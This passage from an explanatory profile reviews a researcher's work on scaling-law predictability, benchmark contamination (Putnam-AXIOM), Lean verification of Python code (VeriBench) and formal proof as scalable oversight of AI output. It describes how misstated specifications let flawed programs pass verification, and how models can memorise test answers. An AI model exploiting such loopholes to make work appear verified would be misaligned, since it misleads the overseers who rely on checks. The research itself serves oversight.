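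For each question, the researchers measured how closely the score followed the computing power used in training. On ARC Challenge, a benchmark of school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when they used the logarithm of the right answer's original probability. After they divided by the other options, this was true of only about 40%, and accuracy did even worse. The metrics lost predictability in the same order in at least 82% of the comparisons across benchmarks and model families.

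Switching to the Brier score did not restore the lost correlation, even though it is continuous. The same switch had made LaMDA's jumps disappear in the 2023 work, but removing a sudden jump from a graph does not necessarily make the next model's score easy to predict. The authors suggested forecasting the probability of every wrong option on every question. They were somewhat encouraged that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together, but for a given probability of the right answer, those of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. They left open whether such forecasts would work.

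The second paper moved from multiple choice to problems where the model writes out its own solution. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tried to predict the performance of an expensive model from cheaper ones. Miranda was third of four authors, and the paper was accepted for ICLR 2026, another major machine learning conference. The metric was pass-at-k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. The simplest of the three formulas that the team tried was

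−log(pass-at-k) = E₀ + C₀ / C^α,

where C is the computing power used in training and the other quantities are constants fitted separately for each k. Here α is positive, and E₀ is the error that would remain however much computing power one added. The second formula replaced C with the number of weights and the number of training tokens. The third used the probability that a model gives to the benchmark's own worked solution.

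The team tested the Pythia models, a public family with 14 million to 12 billion weights, including copies saved at different stages of training. The test problems were 128 school-level ones from the GSM8K benchmark and 128 competition ones from the MATH benchmark. The team then set aside the result of the model trained with the most compute, fitted each formula to the other models' results, and compared its prediction with the actual result.

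On GSM8K, the simplest formula gave useful forecasts for 1 or 100 attempts as long as the data included models with at least about a hundredth of the target's computing power. The error then levelled off at about 10% of −log(pass-at-k). For a true pass rate of 5%, that would mean a forecast between about 3.7% and 6.7%. With only smaller models in the data, the forecasts became unreliable. The second formula fitted the existing data more closely but did not predict much better.

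The third formula's constants were much more stable. On GSM8K they hardly changed even when the team fitted them to models with about a hundred-thousandth of the target's computing power, though on MATH the exponent was stable over only about a hundredfold range. But the formula's forecasts were no more accurate overall. To use it on a model that doesn't exist yet, one would also have to forecast the probability that the model will assign to the worked solutions.

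This is close to the test Wei had asked for, and the result is encouraging over a limited range, but it is far from showing that developers can predict what a frontier model will do. All the models came from one small and fairly old family, which the authors named as the main limitation, and the fitted constants can't hold for models in general. For a single attempt on GSM8K, for example, E₀ was about 2. If the logarithm is natural, this implies that no amount of computing power would raise the pass rate above about 14%, a level other models exceeded years ago.

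Miranda still treats emergence as an open subject. On his short CV, he lists his focus as "scaling laws, formal reasoning, and the emergence of capabilities" in LLMs.

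## Why does he now work on machine-checked proof, and what does he think it can do for AI oversight?

LLMs write mathematics and software faster than people can read it. Miranda thinks machine-checked proof can help people keep up, because a computer can check a long argument while a person checks the short statement of what it proves. This works well in mathematics but is less complete for software. The method also depends on someone writing the statement correctly, which his own experiments suggest is hard.

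### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant that began at Microsoft Research. People use it to write mathematical statements and proofs as well as programs. A very small example is

`theorem two_add_two : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl`

The statement is 2 + 2 = 4, and the proof is the single word `rfl`, which tells Lean to work out both sides and confirm that they are the same. *Construction-Verification* (2026) explains that Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as a program of that type. Many programming languages check that a function meant to return a number doesn't return text. Lean uses the same kind of check to confirm that a proof proves its statement. A small core program, the kernel, does this mechanically, so it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI wrote the proof. Authors can mark a gap in an unfinished proof with the word "sorry", and Lean will accept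 the file with a warning.

The kernel doesn't check whether the statement matches what its author meant. Suppose someone wants to prove that a sorting program works, but states only that the output is in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement, and the kernel will accept the proof. The statement should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. Mistakes like this are the main danger in autoformalization, the automatic translation of informal mathematics or ordinary code into a formal language such as Lean.

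Miranda (2026) bases an argument about oversight on this division of labour in *Asking the Right Question*, a post he wrote in April after his lab discussed whether AI coding assistants improve research. One colleague worried that people skim and trust text they have no time to understand. Another had met students who were sure they had found something but couldn't explain it. Miranda admitted to the same temptation, but said that checking didn't have to mean reading everything. Fermat's Last Theorem has a very long proof but a very short statement. If both are written in Lean, a person only has to check that the Lean statement, with its definitions and assumptions, expresses the theorem.

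He calls this scalable oversight, meaning the supervision of AI work that is too long or difficult for people to check directly. He thinks it has become practical only in the past five years. His examples include Amazon's use of Lean to verify Cedar, its language for access permissions, and Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs in Lean.

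Miranda later added a note about OpenAI's May 2026 announcement that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. He said he didn't understand the construction well enough to comment on the mathematics. He thought the result made formalization more urgent, because informal review by experts won't keep up as models produce more arguments beyond human ability.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

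Most mathematics benchmarks check only a model's final answer. The model may have reached it by bad reasoning, or may have seen it in its training data, which researchers call test set contamination. *Putnam-AXIOM* (Gulati, Miranda and colleagues, 2025) examines both possibilities. The paper appeared at ICML, and Miranda was one of its five equal first authors. The benchmark has 522 problems from the Putnam competition, an annual contest for North American undergraduates. Each has a single final answer that a program can check. For 221 problems, the team had to add a small last step to get such an answer.

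The team also wrote code to generate fresh versions of 100 problems. It changes only the variable names in 63 of them, and changes the numbers too in the other 37. One problem is to find how many points with whole-number coordinates from 0 to 2011 cannot be the end of a certain kind of spiral. The answer is 5n − 2, where n is the largest coordinate, which gives 10,053 for 2011 and 23,398 if 2011 is changed to 4680. A model that can do the reasoning should get both versions right, while one that has memorised 10,053 will fail the second.

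The best model in the study, OpenAI's o1-preview from 2024, solved 41.9% of the full set of 522 problems. Its accuracy fell on the variations, by 19.6 percentage points according to the abstract but 17% according to the results section. The abstract also gives a relative drop of 46.8%, apparently calculated from the score on all 522 problems instead of the 100 originals that match the variations. The exact size of the drop is therefore uncertain. The other eighteen models also did worse on the variations, and for ten of them the 95% confidence intervals didn't overlap.

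To see what contamination would look like, the researchers trained a model on the original problems. Its accuracy rose from 23% to 80% on the originals, but only from 12% to 33% on the variations. Memorisation can therefore produce a large gap, but it may not explain the whole gap in other models, since new wording and numbers could make some problems harder. The test could also miss some memorisation, because renaming the variables leaves the answer unchanged. Miranda has co-written other studies of contamination with Schaeffer.

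Even when o1-preview got the answer right, it often made claims without justifying them, and Gulati and colleagues thought a human marker would give such solutions little credit. They tried to score the reasoning automatically by showing a model the reference solution one token at a time and counting how often it predicted the next token. This takes little compute, but the correlation with final-answer accuracy on Putnam-AXIOM was only 0.52. The model with the highest score, a version of Google's Gemma, solved fewer than 5% of the problems. The method also penalises a correct solution that takes a different route from the reference. Lean's kernel avoids this problem because it accepts any valid proof of the statement.

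### From a Python function to a proof

Miranda's largest project in this area is *VeriBench* (Miranda, Daruru and colleagues, 2026), on which he is the first of 28 authors. It applies the same idea to software. An AI agent receives a Python program and must write a Lean version with tests, theorems and proofs. Tests cover only the inputs someone thought to try, but a theorem can cover every possible input.

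One task is binary search, which looks for a target in a sorted list by checking the middle item, discarding the half that can't contain the target, and repeating. The Python function returns the target's position, or nothing if it isn't there. The project page, Stanford Trustworthy AI Research's *VeriBench*, shows the reference answer in Lean. It begins with the same function, written so that Lean can confirm it always stops. Then come tests. Searching [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] for 3 should give position 2, counting from 0, and searching for 6 should give nothing. A precondition says that the list must be in order, and two theorems describe what the function guarantees:

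- Soundness: if search(list, t) = i, then list[i] = t.
- Completeness: if the list is in order and contains t, then search(list, t) returns a position.

Each theorem needs a proof that the kernel accepts. The file also combines the two into a single correctness theorem, and proves that a second version of the program, written with a loop, always gives the same result. Both main theorems are needed. A function that always returns "not found" is sound, because it never returns a wrong position, and only the completeness theorem rules it out.

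The first version, *VeriBench* (2025), had 113 tasks, and the main difficulty was writing Lean code that compiled. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so on 12.5% of them, and only an agent that repeatedly improved its own work came close to 90%. The 2026 version has 884 tasks, including 460 on security, nearly all in pairs of safe and vulnerable functions, and 282 from fields such as cryptography, aerospace and medical devices.

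The team fully scored the agents on 176 reference files, leaving out the 282 specialist tasks. The score combines the share of files that Lean accepts (a), the share of the agent's theorems that it proves without a "sorry" (b), and how well those theorems match the reference ones on a scale from 0 to 1 (c):

skill = (a × b × c)^(1/3).

Because the formula multiplies the three numbers, an agent that scores zero on any of them scores zero overall.

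| Agent | Skill | Files accepted | Theorems proved | Match with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, running GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 100% | 24% | 0.102 |
| Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6 | 0.22 | 100% | 11% | 0.098 |
| Sonnet 4.6, one attempt without tools | 0.21 | 31% | 28% | 0.105 |
| Leanstral v2 | 0.10 | 29% | 7% | 0.058 |

Miranda and colleagues report higher scores in the ICML 2026 listing for a 452-task version of the benchmark, with 0.42 for Codex, 0.36 for Claude Code and 0.23 for Leanstral. These scores also count the quality of the benchmark's reference files, which is unrelated to the agents' performance.

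The two best agents always produced files that Lean accepted, but they proved less than a quarter of their own theorems, and their theorems matched the reference ones poorly. The researchers concluded that stating the right theorems is at least as much of a bottleneck as proving them. The evidence is suggestive, but the match score has weaknesses. It comes from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also wrote some of the answers. In a separate check, a different AI judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.61 with human ratings and agreed less well on how the answers ranked. In a May draft, the score is described as measuring coverage, so a theorem stronger than the reference would get full credit. In the later version, the same numbers are described as measuring equivalence, so a stronger theorem might lose marks.

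The reference files are also incomplete, with full proofs for only about 57% of a task's reference theorems on average. The project page calls this figure the rate of missing proofs, but the paper defines it as the share of theorems proved.

The published VeriBench scores cover models only up to early 2026 and probably understate what current agents can do. Miranda and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Sosso and colleagues in which Claude Code solved nearly all of CLEVER, a Lean benchmark that requires both a specification and a verified program. Earlier models had fully solved one of its 161 problems. On Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), which tests formally verified proofs in mathematics, four systems had reached 100% by 29 October. Neither benchmark requires an agent to work out the right theorems from existing Python code, so these results don't show how current agents would score on VeriBench.

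Miranda has also helped build tools for working with Lean. He was third of five authors on Pantograph (2025), which lets a program read the state of an unfinished proof and try the next step, as Miranda and colleagues explain in the May draft. He had earlier worked on another Lean tool, the Moogle search engine, at Morph Labs.

### How far does the oversight argument reach?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argued in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, that researchers often claim too much for formal verification. He maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool for testing Python programs, and likes formal verification as one part of a larger set of safety measures. One of his objections is that even a small language model has far too many weights for verification tools to handle. This objection doesn't apply to Miranda's proposal, which is to check what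 a model writes rather than the model itself.

His objection about the physical world is more serious. A proof can show that a program meets its specification, but it can't show that the specification describes reality. To prove that a system is safe in the world, someone must describe the world mathematically and show that the description is accurate. Hatfield-Dodds gave the example of a proposal to make DNA synthesis machines prove that their products are safe for humans. Biologists don't yet know nearly enough to write that specification.

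Miranda concedes much of this. In his post, he says a wrong statement with a valid proof is "worse than no proof at all", and that careless reading remains a problem when people have only the statement to check. In the May draft, Miranda and colleagues warn that a subtle error in a specification carries over into every proof that relies on it. They also say their proofs do not establish that system calls (a program's requests to the operating system) behave as documented.

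VeriBench's proofs also don't show that the Lean program always behaves like the Python one. Only human review and translated unit tests connect the two, so any guarantee about the Python code still depends partly on the kind of finite testing that VeriBench is meant to improve on.

Checking the statement may also be harder than Miranda suggests. He says it takes dramatically less work than checking a proof, which is surely true of Fermat's Last Theorem. But when five experts or project collaborators rated from 0 to 5 how well agents' theorems covered the reference ones, the average correlation between pairs of raters was only about 0.50. Giving such a score is harder than accepting or rejecting one statement, but the raters often disagreed about how much the theorems guaranteed.

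Miranda goes further than most people in suggesting that nearly everything we care about, including love, could in principle be expressed mathematically. He means only that he sees no reason why the structure of a relationship couldn't be described formally. Even if he is right, being able to write a formal statement is different from knowing which one is correct, and the DNA example shows how large that difference can be.

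He also acknowledges Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that some true statements have no proof in a given formal system. He suggests that the limit may not matter in the same way if reality is continuous, and says nobody can test whether it is. This reply doesn't work, because the limit applies to the system in which one writes the proof, and Lean is such a system whatever the universe is like. The VeriBench draft gives a better answer, that these theorems limit what a verifier can settle but don't make it less useful for people to check the question.

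Miranda leaves open whether machines could learn to ask the right questions themselves. He suspects that any obstacle would come from what they are made of rather than how capable they are, because knowing what a human wants may require being human.

### AI in research and peer review

Five days after the oversight post, Miranda (2026) argued in *Embrace AI or Be Left Behind* that researchers who ignore AI are more likely to lose out to people who use it than to machines. When a collaborator said he wanted to opt out of AI-assisted peer review, Miranda replied that he felt "morally obliged" to say that AI is allowed, and he gives the same answer to students who ask about using it in research. He thinks AI systems are already better than the average practitioner at peer review, coding and mathematical reasoning, but that people still have the advantage, for now, in choosing problems and designing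 a process that catches errors.

He also writes that once these systems have absorbed all human knowledge, he doesn't see why anyone would doubt them. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier post, which recommends Lean precisely because it lets people check a proof without having to trust the model. Peer review has no equivalent of Lean's kernel, the program that checks each proof, so the worry about skimming and trusting applies there in full. The later post is about careers and research practice, and shouldn't be read as a position on catastrophic risk or on how soon AI will reach a particular level.

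### Judging a whole proof at once

In May and June 2026, Miranda turned to whether models should write one token at a time at all. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has argued that errors build up in this approach. If each token has a probability ε of introducing an error that the model can't repair, the chance that T tokens are all correct is

(1 − ε)^T.

This is the same arithmetic as in the mirage paper. With an error rate of 1% per token, the chance of success halves about every 70 tokens, and with a rate of 0.1% it halves about every 700.

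Miranda accepts the formula's algebra but questions whether real errors are independent, equally likely at every step and impossible to repair. A system that writes Lean can use a verifier to check a step and retry the step if it fails. He therefore treats the formula as a "motivation, not a theorem", and suggests that comparing models with and without a verifier may be more useful than abandoning token-by-token generation.

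The energy-based models he is exploring score a whole sequence at once, so they have no separate steps at which errors can build up. But turning their energies into probabilities takes far more computation. An ordinary LLM with a vocabulary of V tokens compares V options at each of T steps, or V × T in total, whereas an energy-based model would have to sum over all V^T possible sequences. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a sequence of ten, that is 500,000 options for the LLM and roughly 10^47 sequences for the energy-based model.

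Miranda compares Lean's kernel to a hand-built energy function that assigns 0 to a valid proof and infinity to an invalid one. The comparison explains why he wants to test energy-based models on Lean, but a score with only two values doesn't distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt, so a trained model would have to learn that difference. He also notes that score matching, the training method he favours, needs continuous inputs and would have to be adapted for text.

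He guesses that token-by-token models work well in practice because large companies have used more data and computing power to lower the error rate. A university lab can't match those resources. He proposes instead to convert an existing open LLM into an energy-based model and compare the two approaches using the same model size, data and computing power. The June posts report no results.
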